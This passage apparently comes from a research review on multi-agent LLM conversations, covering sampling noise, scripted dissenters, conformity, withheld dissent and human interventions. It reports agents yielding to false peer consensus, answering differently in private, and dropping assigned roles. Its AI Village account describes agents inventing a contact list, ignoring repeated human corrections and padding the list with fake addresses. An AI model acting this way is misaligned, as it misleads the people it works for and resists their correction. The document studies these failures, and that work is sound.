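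In work with a clearer purpose, a temperature that is too low can cause loops. *GPTNT* (2026) tests two agents cooperating on a bomb-defusing video game. In preliminary runs at temperatures of 0.3 or below, models got stuck repeating unproductive thoughts and actions, so the researchers chose 0.6. *F-Actor* (2026) reports that spoken dialogue became livelier and more coherent as the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0, though speech quality fell slightly. Even at a moderate temperature of 0.7, most conversations between the two base models that Maiti and colleagues connected became repetitive.

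In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of three agents discussed research ideas either as equals or under a leader. The groups of equals produced more varied ideas at all three temperatures tested, from 0.3 to 1.0. A developer whose agents work under a leader might therefore get more variety by removing the leader than by raising the temperature.

### False reports about an agent's own actions

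Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found that an agent's results improved when it received false reports about what its actions had done. The task was the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. The agent must work out which parts block which and free a target part. In a simulated version, GPT-4o received a written description of the parts' positions. With a set probability, the software reported the opposite of what the last move had done.

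With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 7 out of 30 trials. Success peaked at about 20 out of 30 when 40% of the reports were false, and declined at higher levels. About 80% of trials with accurate reports contained a repeated sequence of three or more moves. This share was about a quarter lower when 40% of the reports were false, and rose again at higher levels.

Zenkri and Brock set the noise levels themselves, and the difference is too large to plausibly be luck, so noise very probably caused the improvement in this simulation. The evidence that noise helped by breaking loops is only a correlation. More loops went with less success (r = −0.69), but failed trials use up all their moves while successful ones stop early, so failed trials have more chances to contain a repeat. The study also defines a loop very broadly. By a rough calculation, picking at random among four parts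 for 20 moves, the study's limit, would produce a repeated sequence of three about three quarters of the time.

At 40% noise, the reports are only slightly more informative than coin tosses. An agent that does best with almost useless feedback is probably not learning much from accurate feedback either, and moving parts at random might have worked just as well. Zenkri and Brock warn that the higher success rate does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Their tests with a real robot also suggested that noise helps, but each condition had only ten trials. OpenAI's o1 reached an 80% success rate within 11 steps using camera images, which it often misread, and within 15 using exact descriptions.

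### Noisy bots in human groups

The idea that a little noise can help a group predates conversations between language models. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) asked groups of people to solve a coloring puzzle. Each of the 20 players in a network chose green, orange or purple and saw only the colors of their direct neighbors. The group succeeded if no two neighbors had the same color within five minutes. Groups often got stuck with a clash remaining even though every player had made the best choice given their neighbors' colors, and they could then solve the puzzle only if someone made things temporarily worse.

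In some sessions, simple programs, or bots, replaced three of the players. The bots picked whichever color reduced clashes with their neighbors, but some versions chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones, or random ones.

Of the nine combinations, only bots with 10% noise in the best-connected positions clearly helped. Of the 20 groups with these bots, 17 solved the puzzle, compared with 20 of the 30 groups without bots, and the median time was 103.1 seconds instead of 232.4. In a single comparison, chance alone would produce a difference in solving times this large about 1.5% of the time. It would do so more often across nine comparisons, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

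The bots' effect on the game depended on their noise level and their position in the network. Among bots in central positions, those with no noise reduced the number of clashes but prolonged dead ends, while those with 30% noise shortened dead ends but caused more clashes. Central bots with 10% noise made clashes fewer and dead ends shorter. They also led people in central positions to make more random moves and people at the edge to make fewer. Bots at the edge had less influence on the rest of the network, whatever their noise level.

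*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) found a similar trade-off in simulations without people. The agents could stay stuck if there was too little noise, but with too much, at least one agent was nearly always choosing a wrong color. The best amount of noise depended on the network. Under the paper's simplest noise rule, randomness hindered the agents when each had about 20 neighbors.

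These results may not carry over to language. Every random color is a legal move that a player can soon reverse, but a random phrase may mean nothing and will stay in the context. Players in the coloring game can also use the number of clashes to decide which changes to keep, while two agents exchanging compliments have no similar measure of whether a new subject would be better. Position also matters less in a conversation between two agents, which has no center. A group chat in which everyone reads everything most resembles the dense networks where Jones and colleagues found noise unhelpful.

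A later experiment used a task closer to language, in which people searched for words. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that bots helped by passing players' guesses to distant parts of the network. The bots lost this advantage when players could no longer tell which areas were worth searching. So the bots contributed relevant material from elsewhere, not random words. *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* notes that part of the benefit may still have come from the extra connections the bots created.

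### Finding the right amount

A developer could tune the noise as follows:

1. Record the current temperature, the rule for discarding unlikely tokens, and whether the software keeps only the most probable of several replies. Check that the model allows changes at all, since some, such as o1, fix the temperature.
2. Run the same starting points at several temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, with at least 20 conversations at each. Near the end of each conversation, measure repetition, distance from the brief, task success, and the share of unreadable messages or failed commands.
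3. Choose the lowest temperature that reduces repetition without reducing task success, and confirm it on new conversations, because the best of four settings may have won partly by luck.
4. If loops remain, add noise only when a check detects repetition, then return to the normal setting. Jones and colleagues found that agents were less likely to create too much noise when they made random choices only while they had a clash.
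5. If an agent keeps repeating a failed action, have the software choose another permitted action at random. This adds variety without giving the agent false information.

The clearest sign of too little noise is an agent that repeats an action that has already failed several times. Another is that sampling the next message five times produces five nearly identical messages. In that case, the context probably favors one continuation so strongly that raising the temperature slightly will change little.

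With too much noise, agents put stray characters in commands, use words from unrelated languages, and change names or amounts between messages for no reason. Their vocabulary may keep growing after they have stopped working on the task. If agents still loop at a temperature of 0.9 and already garble their commands at 1.2, a temperature in between is unlikely to help much, and the conversation probably needs new material.

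## Assigning an agent to disagree

A scripted dissenter can stop agents from settling on a wrong answer, but it can also talk them out of a right one. In the experiments so far, dissent helped most when the dissenter was correct or when the group would usually have been wrong without it. Almost all of these experiments used questions with a right answer, so there is little evidence on whether a dissenter can keep a long, open-ended conversation from drifting.

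### Devil's advocates in human groups

Organizations have long appointed devil's advocates to prevent groupthink, in which the wish to agree keeps members from examining a decision. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people playing this role with people who sincerely held a minority view, and found that sincere dissent was better at stimulating thought. This may be because listeners can dismiss an objection more easily when they know the speaker doesn't believe it.

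*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses of appointed advocates found in earlier research: they often have no real disagreement to express, risk being shunned for challenging powerful members, and can't speak accurately for people who are keeping quiet. In the paper's experiment, 24 groups of three "senior" members and one "junior" discussed decisions online while a language model posted counterarguments to the majority view. The counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and raised satisfaction. In another condition, the junior could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe. The study focused on how members experienced the discussion, so it doesn't show whether the groups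 made better decisions.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately 138 groups of three people chose the best of three job candidates. In this task, which psychologists call a hidden profile task, each member held some private information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without help, and in 52 of 92 groups (56.5%) with an AI facilitator that did not know the answer.

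The facilitator played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, but it also summarized the discussion and prompted quiet members. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three actions, so the devil's advocacy may have contributed a lot or nothing. Groups with a facilitator also reached unanimous decisions more often, which suggests that a few well-timed objections don't necessarily leave a group divided.

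### Writing the script

The dissenter needs the original question, any source documents, and the current proposal with the reasons for it. It should write down its own answer before reading anyone else's, so that the developer can later tell whether it really disagreed. If another agent already holds a minority answer, the software can ask that agent to argue for it instead, which is closer to sincere dissent than a scripted objection.

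A good time for the dissenter to speak is after the other agents have given independent answers and started to agree, but before the decision is final. Lee and colleagues' system intervened every eight messages, which gave each of the four members time to state a view and reply to someone else's. Córdova and colleagues had a model score each possible intervention from 0 to 100 after every message, and the facilitator spoke only if the highest score was above 70. A fixed interval is simpler, but it makes the dissenter object even when nothing is worth objecting to.

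Each objection should identify the claim it disputes and give a reason that the other agents can check. A basic instruction might read: "Find the strongest reason to reject the current proposal. Name the claim you dispute, cite the passage or calculation that counts against it, and say what would settle the matter. Don't repeat an objection that someone has already answered." Lee and colleagues' system asked questions instead of stating direct counterarguments, and it compared each new message with earlier ones to avoid repetition. A developer can also let the agent report that it found no serious objection. This makes the agent an ordinary critic rather than a scripted dissenter, but it won't have to invent a case against a right answer.

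Someone other than the dissenter should decide, such as a judge agent or the remaining agents by vote. The dissenter's vote shouldn't count, because it reflects an instruction and not a judgment about the answer. In a group of three, that vote would settle the outcome whenever the other two disagreed.

### One correct voice among wrong ones

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found that a single dissenter had a very large effect. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train models to give answers people like.) They used 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy that Llama 3.1 8B could answer confidently on its own. They then showed Llama responses from three other models, all arguing for the same wrong answer, followed by a line stating that all three agreed.

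The researchers counted the model as yielding when its internal activity, late in processing, was closer to the usual pattern for the wrong answer than to that for the right one. This should track the model's answers closely, but it isn't a count of what the model wrote. They also varied where the other models' responses appeared:

| Where the responses appeared | Three wrong peers | Two wrong, one right with an argument | Two wrong, one right with no argument |
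|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 75.75% | 5.25% | 13.25% |
| As the model's own earlier messages | 97.75% | 24.50% | 34.75% |
| As the output of a tool | 97.75% | 44.25% | 55.25% |

In the last column, the dissenter only said that it disagreed and named the right answer. This kept 80 to 90% of the benefit, so the model was responding mainly to which answer the dissenter endorsed. The model yielded more often when the dissenter gave deliberately weak reasons (44.25% of the time in the second framing and 67.50% in the third) than when the dissenter gave no reasons.

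A dissenting peer may help partly by removing the claim that the peers are unanimous. In a version with unnamed peers, adding a line that all three agreed raised yielding from 35.75% to 81.00%. That line is false once one peer dissents, so the drop from 75.75% to 5.25% with a dissenter could partly reflect its absence. Developers can apply this without a dissenter by leaving announcements of consensus out of the agents' prompts. An instruction to be skeptical of claims about other models' answers also cut yielding to three named peers from 75.75% to 10.75%, but it was much less effective against a bare assertion that mentioned no other models.

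The dissenter in this experiment always named the right answer, and the model already knew that answer. In general, a scripted dissenter has to oppose the group even when the group is right, and the model may not know the answer. In other conditions of the study, the model yielded less than 13% of the time when three peers argued for the right answer and one for a wrong one, with the responses in the user's message. It yielded on 64% of questions when it saw no peers, only a sentence stating that a wrong answer was correct. A mistaken dissenter is therefore probably much more dangerous in a conversation between two agents than in a group with several correct members.

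One misleading agent can do considerable damage even in a group. In Nilayam and colleagues' Llama panels, one such member more than doubled the share of questions on which an honest agent gave up a right answer.

### Rescued and broken agreements

Whether a dissenter helps overall depends on how often the group is right before it speaks. Suppose that agents agree on 100 questions, and that a dissenter leads them to correct 30% of their wrong agreements but to abandon 5% of their right ones:

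| Agreements right at the start | Wrong ones rescued | Right ones broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 2 | +16 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 4.75 | −3.25 |

The same dissenter is very useful to the first group and harmful to the third. If *p* is the share of agreements that are right, *r* the chance of rescuing a wrong one and *b* the chance of breaking a right one, then

net change = (1 − p) × r − p × b.

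The dissenter leaves the group's accuracy unchanged when *r*/*b* equals *p*/(1 − *p*). To reach that point at 80% accuracy, it must be four times as likely to rescue a wrong agreement as to break a right one, and at 95%, 19 times as likely. Developers can estimate *r* and *b* by running the group with and without the dissenter on questions with known answers. Using the dissenter only in cases where the group is more likely to be wrong lowers *p*, which makes a net gain more likely.

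### A dissenter for clinical questions

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed a dissenter called the Catfish Agent for multiple-choice medical questions. It is meant to prevent "silent agreement," in which medical agents settle on a diagnosis without discussing it. The name comes from the idea that a catfish keeps the sardines in its tank moving.

A moderator agent first rates each question as basic, intermediate or advanced:

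- For a basic question, the moderator writes a diagnosis, and the Catfish comments only if it finds a meaningful flaw.
- For an intermediate question, several expert agents answer independently and then discuss the case. The Catfish takes part within a specialty that the moderator has assigned to it.
- For an advanced question, several teams work in turn, each building on the last team's report. The Catfish chooses its own specialty and can challenge any team, and the members have to respond.

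The Catfish also adjusts its tone to the level of agreement. It asks gentle questions when the agents start to agree on the basis of thin evidence, probes their assumptions when they reach a conclusion without good support, and challenges them bluntly when they agree quickly and uncritically. The moderator always makes the final decision.

In one example, a patient with diabetes and kidney disease had a blood pressure of 140/84. The first team favored replacing one of her drugs with another that protects the kidneys. The Catfish, acting as a kidney specialist, objected that this would not lower her blood pressure enough. It proposed adding amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and asked how the team would otherwise reach the target without raising her potassium. The team accepted the proposal. The next team, whose discussion the Catfish chose not to join, went back to the kidney drug. An objection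 that persuades one team can be lost at the next handover unless the report includes it.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the design on difficult questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with every agent running on GPT-4o:

| Version | Accuracy on all questions | Intermediate questions with silent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish | 36% | 61.8% |
| Catfish advises the moderator only | 39% | 51.5% |
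| Catfish joins the teams only | 44% | 33.3% |
| Both, without adjusting its tone | 45% | 23.3% |
| Both, with adjusted tone | 50% | 17.1% |

The fall in silence is weak evidence of better thinking, because an agent told to object gives the others something to answer. The rise in accuracy is stronger evidence. The whole-number percentages suggest a test of about 100 questions, so the differences between neighboring rows could easily be chance, but the full 14-point rise is less likely to be.

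The comparison did not equalize computation, and the Catfish adds work for every agent that replies to it. A vote over several step-by-step answers from GPT-4o scored 37% on the same MedQA questions, well below the full system. On difficult medical questions from MMLU, the vote scored 30.1%, slightly above the full system's 28.8%.

These tests also favored dissent because they used only questions that models find hard. If the agents' agreements were right only 36% of the time, like their answers overall, the Catfish could be almost 1.8 times as likely to overturn a right agreement as to correct a wrong one without lowering accuracy. On routine questions that the agents nearly always get right, the same design might lower accuracy.

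### Changing how agreeable the agents are

Developers can also make the ordinary debaters more willing to disagree. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for eight levels of agreeableness. These range from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is ready to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which puts harmony ahead of accuracy. Pairs of agents running on Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B then debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds.

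The worst pairs usually contained two very agreeable agents, and many of the best paired an agreeable agent with a troublemaker. But the gains over ordinary prompts were small on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Two Qwen agents scored 83.87% in their best combination and 83.62% with ordinary prompts, a difference of about three questions. When Qwen debated Llama, two troublemakers did best, scoring 82.06%, compared with 81.00% for ordinary prompts.

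The researchers tried 45 combinations for the first pair and 81 for the second, so the best result in each set is probably partly due to luck. A single Qwen agent working alone scored 85.50%, higher than either pair. The prompts mattered more on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the best and worst combinations for Llama and Qwen were 5.9 points apart. Much of that gap arose because very agreeable agents performed poorly, so the safest conclusion is to avoid asking debaters to be very agreeable.

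Adding a judge helped much more than changing the debaters' manner. On CommonsenseQA, a judge running on Qwen raised the score of the ordinary Qwen and Llama pair from 81.00% to 86.49%. Some of this gain probably came from settling disputes the debaters had left unresolved. Changing how agreeable the judge was made little difference. A developer with time to improve only one part of a debate would probably gain more from choosing the judge than from adjusting the debaters' manner.

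### Disagreement that agents keep to themselves

Sometimes a group doesn't need an artificial dissenter because one of its members already disagrees but goes along with the majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of this situation, in which each agent has a private answer and a public one. It uses three quantities:

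- *c*, the withholding rate, is the chance that an agent states the majority's answer when its private answer differs.
- *a*, the internalization rate, is the chance that an agent doing so also adopts that answer privately.
- *γ*, the net correction rate, measures how strongly open disagreement moves agents toward the right answer. It is negative if disagreement tends to move them away from it.

Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong and only a few agents have the right answer. In each round, the group loses a share *c* × *a* of these correct agents because they conform and then change their minds. It gains a share (1 − *c*) × *γ* because others speak up and prompt the group to reconsider. The number of correct agents is therefore multiplied by

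1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

in each round. It grows only if *c* is below a critical rate, c* = γ/(γ + a).

For example, suppose agents always reconsider when everyone they can see disagrees with them, and then end up right 80% of the time and wrong 20%, so *γ* is 0.6. If *a* is 0.5, the critical rate is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. When agents withhold 40% of their disagreements, the correct minority grows by 16% a round, but when they withhold 70%, it shrinks by 17%. This threshold exists only if each agent sees at least three others, so it doesn't apply to a conversation between two agents.

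Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models on a hidden profile task. To measure an agent's private answer, they asked it the same question in a separate query and told it that no one would see the reply. This shows whether the agent answers differently in private, but not what it actually believes. They told agents to answer honestly in some discussions, gave no such instruction in others, and told agents to value cohesion in the rest. Agents withheld more as the pressure to conform increased, and groups further above their critical rate gained less from discussion.

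The researchers then set the withholding rate directly for four of the models. Making agents always withhold nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Making them always speak openly increased the gain only for GPT-4o mini, because the other three models' private and public answers already matched. Telling agents to state disagreement honestly is therefore an easy first step, but it helps only if they are withholding disagreement.

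Speaking up may also fail to change the other agents' answers. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less, but both their private and public answers tended to shift to the majority's. They also mostly shared evidence for their own choice and held back clues that pointed to the right answer. On MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, *γ* was always negative, so under the model that defines *γ*, a group that started out wrong would not correct itself even if its agents withheld nothing. A dissenter instructed to look for evidence against its own answer might share some of the withheld clues, but the study did not test this.

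### When the dissenter changes sides

An agent instructed to oppose the group may not keep doing so. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system that assesses political statements using agents with different roles. A critical advocate argues against each statement, and a charitable one looks for the best case for it. Both receive a fact-check report. Dietrich ran each advocate five times on 30 statements in English and had another model, Mistral Large, judge from the text which role the advocate had actually played.

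The advocates tended to keep their roles when their own ratings of the facts supported those roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the critical advocate, stayed critical in all 22 runs in which it gave the statement the lowest rating for factual quality, in 78% of runs with the next-lowest rating, and in none of the 56 runs in which its rating was neutral or positive. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the charitable advocate, always stayed charitable when it rated the facts positively, about half the time when its rating was neutral, and never when its rating was negative.

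Models probably resist a role less strongly than these results suggest. The charitable advocate's prompt gave the fact-check priority over the role, so a model that abandoned the role was partly following its instructions. Each advocate also produced the factual rating in the same run as the text, so a text that criticized a statement would naturally come with a low rating. Mistral Large kept the charitable advocate's role in 67% of runs, compared with 39% for Claude, but Mistral was also judging its own texts in those runs.

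This failure can help a group trying to find the right answer, because a dissenter that gives way when the facts support the group will disrupt fewer correct agreements. But a developer who expects two sides of an argument may get only one, while the transcript still labels one speaker as the critic. Agents also change sides without a fact-check, as some GPT models did in Ko and Geiping's debates. Repeating the role instruction before every turn may help keep the dissenter in its role, and a judge model can check whether each of the dissenter's messages still opposes the proposal.

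### Assigned perspectives

A milder way to add disagreement is to give each agent its own approach to the task, so that no agent has to argue that a right answer is wrong. This suits creative work especially well, where a group needs different ideas more than a verdict. For example, Nguyen and colleagues gave copies of one model different ways of thinking, or "cognitive lenses," and showed each copy only the answers least like its own.

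They compared this method with giving the copies professions, such as economist, lawyer and historian. For argumentative essays written by Qwen3-8B, they scored the variety of the final answers in groups of five separate runs, so the highest possible score was 5:

| Method | Variety | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 1.47 | 80.6 |
| Debate with professions | 1.67 | 82.3 |
| Debate with lenses and selective reading | 2.24 | 82.8 |

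The professions made the first answers more varied, but the differences then faded about as quickly as in ordinary debate. They faded more slowly with lenses alone, and more slowly still with selective reading alone. The agents that only read selectively began with less variety, however, because they all had the same instructions. A developer who wants agents to stay different should therefore control what they read as well as their roles.

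Variety also depends on which answers each agent reads. When Qwen agents wrote scientific ideas, variety was 2.75 if each agent read the two answers most like its own, 2.88 if it read two at random, and 3.04 if it read the two least similar. Quality stayed between 72.1 and 72.8. Reading only one other answer kept more variety but noticeably lowered quality.

People mostly agreed with these scores, judging five answers from the new method more varied than five from ordinary debate for 35 of 40 prompts. However, some of the more unusual answers were less relevant or broke a condition in the prompt. On practical puzzles that allow only a few household objects, Gemma 3 12B scored 80.2 for quality with the new method and 81.1 with ordinary debate.

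### Signs that the dissenter is failing

*Ritual objections* could apply to almost any proposal. For example, the dissenter asks whether the group has considered the risks, the others thank it for an important point, and the proposal stays the same. A developer can test an objection by moving it into the transcript of an unrelated task. If it still fits, it isn't specific to the proposal. Another sign of ritual objections is that the dissenter almost never changes a decision.

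*Endless dispute* occurs when the dissenter keeps raising points that the group has already answered. Further messages then use more compute without adding evidence. The software can keep a list of objections and mark each one as answered, accepted or still open. It also needs a stopping rule. In the Catfish system, discussion of an intermediate question ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the agents agree and two interventions in a row fail to produce real disagreement.

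The most serious failure is an agent giving up a right answer. It is also the hardest to notice in a transcript, because the agent can look open-minded. The developer can detect these changes by recording every agent's answer before and after each objection. On questions with known answers, the developer can also count how many right answers the group lost and how many wrong ones it corrected. On other tasks, an agent that changes its answer should have to name the fact or argument that changed its mind. If it can cite only the dissenter's confidence, the software should restore the earlier answer and send the question to the judge.

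## Bringing people into the conversation at intervals

A human turn is a message that a person writes and inserts into an exchange between agents. In two experiments, mixed groups of people and models ended up with more varied ideas than groups of models alone. But people took about half of the turns in the mixed groups, which is far more than would be practical for most developers. In a third experiment, when people took part less often, most of the benefit disappeared.

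### What a person's message can supply

Suppose two agents are planning a workshop and have spent thirty messages refining its title. A person could interrupt with any of the following:

- *New information:* "The room only holds 40 people."
- *A different style:* the agents' own latest proposal, in a person's blunter words.
- *A correction:* "The budget is $2,000, not $20,000."
- *A decision:* "Use the second title."
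- *A reason to stop:* "This is good enough. Send me the plan."

Some of these don't need a person. Software could look up the room size, and a timer could end the conversation. If new information accounts for most of the benefit, a developer may only need to give the agents better access to facts.

Researchers could test these effects separately by copying one drifting conversation several times and inserting a different kind of message into each copy at the same point. Two more copies would show whether it matters if a person or a model writes the message. In one, a person would reword an agent's message without adding facts, and in the other, a model would deliver the new fact. Few experiments have done this, and most put people into the group and measure the overall result.

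### Stories that people and models rewrite

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had participants pass stories around a five-by-five grid for 25 rounds. In each round, the participant at each position chose a story from a neighboring position and elaborated on it. Every story descended from the same opening, in which a man named John can't find his front-door key and then hears his cat playing with it inside. People filled every position in one condition, GPT-4o filled every position in another, and the third was meant to be half people and half GPT-4o. Each person wrote only once, and the researchers did not tell people that some stories might come from a model.

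They measured variety by comparing the words in each pair of stories, giving more weight to distinctive words. A separate group of 100 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5.

| Measure | People only | GPT-4o only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variety | 0.823 | 0.880 | 0.860 |
| Average creativity | 2.48 | 3.57 | 2.33 |
| Change in creativity from start to end | −0.13 | +0.46 | +0.26 |

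Variety fell by 0.034 over the rounds in the GPT-4o network and rose by 0.098 in the mixed one, which ended with the most varied stories of the three. But the mixed network's stories scored on average 1.24 points lower for creativity than the GPT-4o network's, and the gap grew because the GPT-4o network's ratings rose faster.

Shiiku and colleagues attribute the result to differences in what people and GPT-4o kept from the story. People kept John, the cat and the keys, while GPT-4o dropped them and moved toward words like "cosmic" and "celestial," rather like the Claude instances that ended up discussing cosmic unity. On this explanation, people in the mixed network supplied continuity and the model supplied new ideas. But the original words lasted to the end only in the all-human network, so people in the mixed network did not fully preserve the story.

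Part of the extra variety could also come from simply pooling two kinds of writing. Suppose that two stories by people have an average similarity of 0.18, two by the model 0.12, and one of each only 0.05. In a large collection with equal numbers of both, the average similarity is

¼ × 0.18 + ¼ × 0.12 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.10.

The variety is then 0.90, higher than for either kind of author alone, even though nobody has changed how they write. But pooling alone wouldn't easily explain why variety rose over time. In a later talk, Shiiku and colleagues reported that models also kept more of their own variety when they interacted with people.

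The experiment has two apparent weaknesses. First, each condition had 625 contributions, exactly enough for one grid of 25 positions over 25 rounds, so the experiment seems to have compared a single network of each kind. The stories in a network are not independent observations because they descend from each other. Second, people made about 41% of the contributions in the mixed network (254, compared with 371 from GPT-4o).

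*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a larger follow-up with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI participants, again found the most variety in mixed networks. This time, the mixed networks also had high creativity, so the large loss of creativity in the first experiment may not be typical.

### Searching for a hidden word

Variety is easier to judge in a task with a measurable goal. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite." After each guess, a word-embedding model scored how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. An exact match would score about 202. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and the player in each round saw the best guess so far and its score.

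In the mixed games, the software assigned each round at random to a person or to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers averaged the best score from every round and also counted what share of the guesses in a game were different words:

| Players | Average best score | Share of different words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 | 0.29 |
| Gemini only | 65.3 | 0.37 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | 0.37 |
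| People and Gemini | 87.8 | 0.58 |
| One person playing all ten rounds | between the Gemini-only and mixed groups | 0.86 |

People playing alone had the most varied guesses but did worse than the mixed groups, so variety by itself is a poor goal. A player who picked words at random from a dictionary would rarely repeat one but hardly ever get close to the target. Lower variety can also be a good sign, since groups with people in them repeated more words as they got closer to the answer. Low variety combined with low scores, as with Gemini, is a much clearer sign of being stuck. Raising Gemini's temperature made its guesses slightly more varied but didn't improve its score.

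The 0.86 is probably partly due to memory as well. A person who plays all ten rounds can remember which words have already failed. A new player sees only the best guess and may repeat the others.

In mixed games, people scored about the same as in all-human groups, but Gemini did much better than with copies of itself. When Gemini played alone, it stayed close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, even when that guess was poor. People moved farther away when the guess was poor, and this new direction apparently helped by often giving the next Gemini player a better place to start. The benefit was mostly speed, because all-human groups caught up with the mixed ones in the last two rounds.

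Adding GPT-5.1 raised Gemini's score by 7.6 points, about a third of the 22.5 points that people added, and did not make the guesses more varied. Every player also received a score after each guess, so the group could tell whether a person's strange suggestion was good. Agents in an open-ended conversation usually don't get this kind of feedback.

Both studies mixed people in throughout, so neither shows how rare human turns can be and still help. The word game could provide a first estimate, because the number of rounds people played in each game was random. People played an average of 5.1 of the ten rounds, and probably between two and eight in most games. Comparing games at the two ends of that range would show whether two human rounds help nearly as much as eight.

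### How often people take part

In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) varied the share of rounds guided by people. Vibe coding means telling a model in ordinary language what a program should do and letting it write the code. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal as computer graphics over 15 rounds. In each round, a selector chose the better of the latest two versions, an instructor wrote what to change, and GPT-5 wrote the new code. Either people or GPT-5 filled the first two roles. Other people then rated how closely the results matched the original picture.

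The ratings below are for the last three rounds. The top and bottom ones follow from the differences that Hu and colleagues report.

| Rounds with people as selector and instructor | Rating | Share of the full human benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.70 | 100% |
| 75% | 2.23 | 54% |
| 50% | 2.02 | 33% |
| 25% | 1.85 | 17% |
| 0% | 1.68 | 0% |

Giving GPT-5 a quarter of the rounds removed almost half the benefit. With people in a quarter of the rounds, the improvement over GPT-5 alone was small enough that it could be due to chance. None of the mixed chains improved over the rounds, although the all-human chains did. Hu and colleagues conclude that a little AI guidance could push the work in a direction that people could not fully correct later.

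The experiment placed the human rounds at random, so it tested the effect of their number but not their timing. Four human turns at the start might work much better or much worse than four scattered ones. Researchers could test this by adapting the design in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which uses simulated 28-turn conversations. Some conditions add a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24, while others add one only when judges' ratings indicate that one is needed. The reminders are automatic prompts, but people could write them instead.

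Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 gave a little over half the benefit of replacing it with people. When Opus 4.5 wrote all the instructions and made all the selections, the final rating was 2.25, about the same as when people took 75% of the rounds and GPT-5 took the rest, but clearly below the 2.70 for people alone. With Gemini 3 Pro in both roles, the rating was only 1.81. Models have improved since then, so human turns may now add less to a task like this. It makes sense to try a better model before hiring people to supervise the current one.

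*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) also provides some evidence on how long a person's influence lasts. Moltbook is an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and many owners secretly steered what their agents posted. Li identified these agents by their irregular posting times and measured how quickly the character of an opening post faded through the replies. The half-life was 0.58 reply levels for threads that people had apparently started and 0.72 for the others. At those rates, the first reply keeps about 30% and 38% of the original character, respectively.

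These figures suggest that the effect of a single human message fades fast, but they are rough. Nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post, so long chains were rare. Irregular timing is also an uncertain sign of human involvement, and Li found that it did not correlate with other possible signs, such as promotional language.

People can cause drift as well as correct it. Li examined six themes that made Moltbook famous, including a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity. None came from a clearly autonomous agent, and four were traced to accounts that posted irregularly, which suggests that people were prompting them.

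In practice, human messages can be far rarer than in any of these experiments. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a community where 239 agents received 4,866 messages from people in four weeks. Each agent received less than one human message a day on average, and the agents processed about 3.6 million tokens for every human message.

### Long projects with human visitors

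The AI Village is a public project in which several agents from different developers pursue a shared goal for about two hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, and people could join the group chat for much of the project. The organizers' reports describe single cases without a comparison group, but they show what happened when real people wrote in the chat.

A case from 2025 shows that people's corrections can fail. Four agents were planning a public event when OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, all four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. One agent eventually "rebuilt" the list from its own inbox, using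 the addresses of the other agents and the help desk.

Giving the agents a decision worked much better in the same project. They had no budget and had spent almost three weeks looking for a venue. The organizers told them to drop the search and pick a park, and o3 immediately chose one. New information could also help, as when a visitor pointed out that the agents could book a library room online instead of by phone.

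Perhaps "Pick a park" worked better because it gave the agents a next step, whereas "the list does not exist" left them with their original job of inviting people and a file that seemed to contradict the correction. The organizers' authority may have mattered too. A more effective correction might have been "The list never existed. Delete the file, remove it from your notes, and invite people on Twitter instead."

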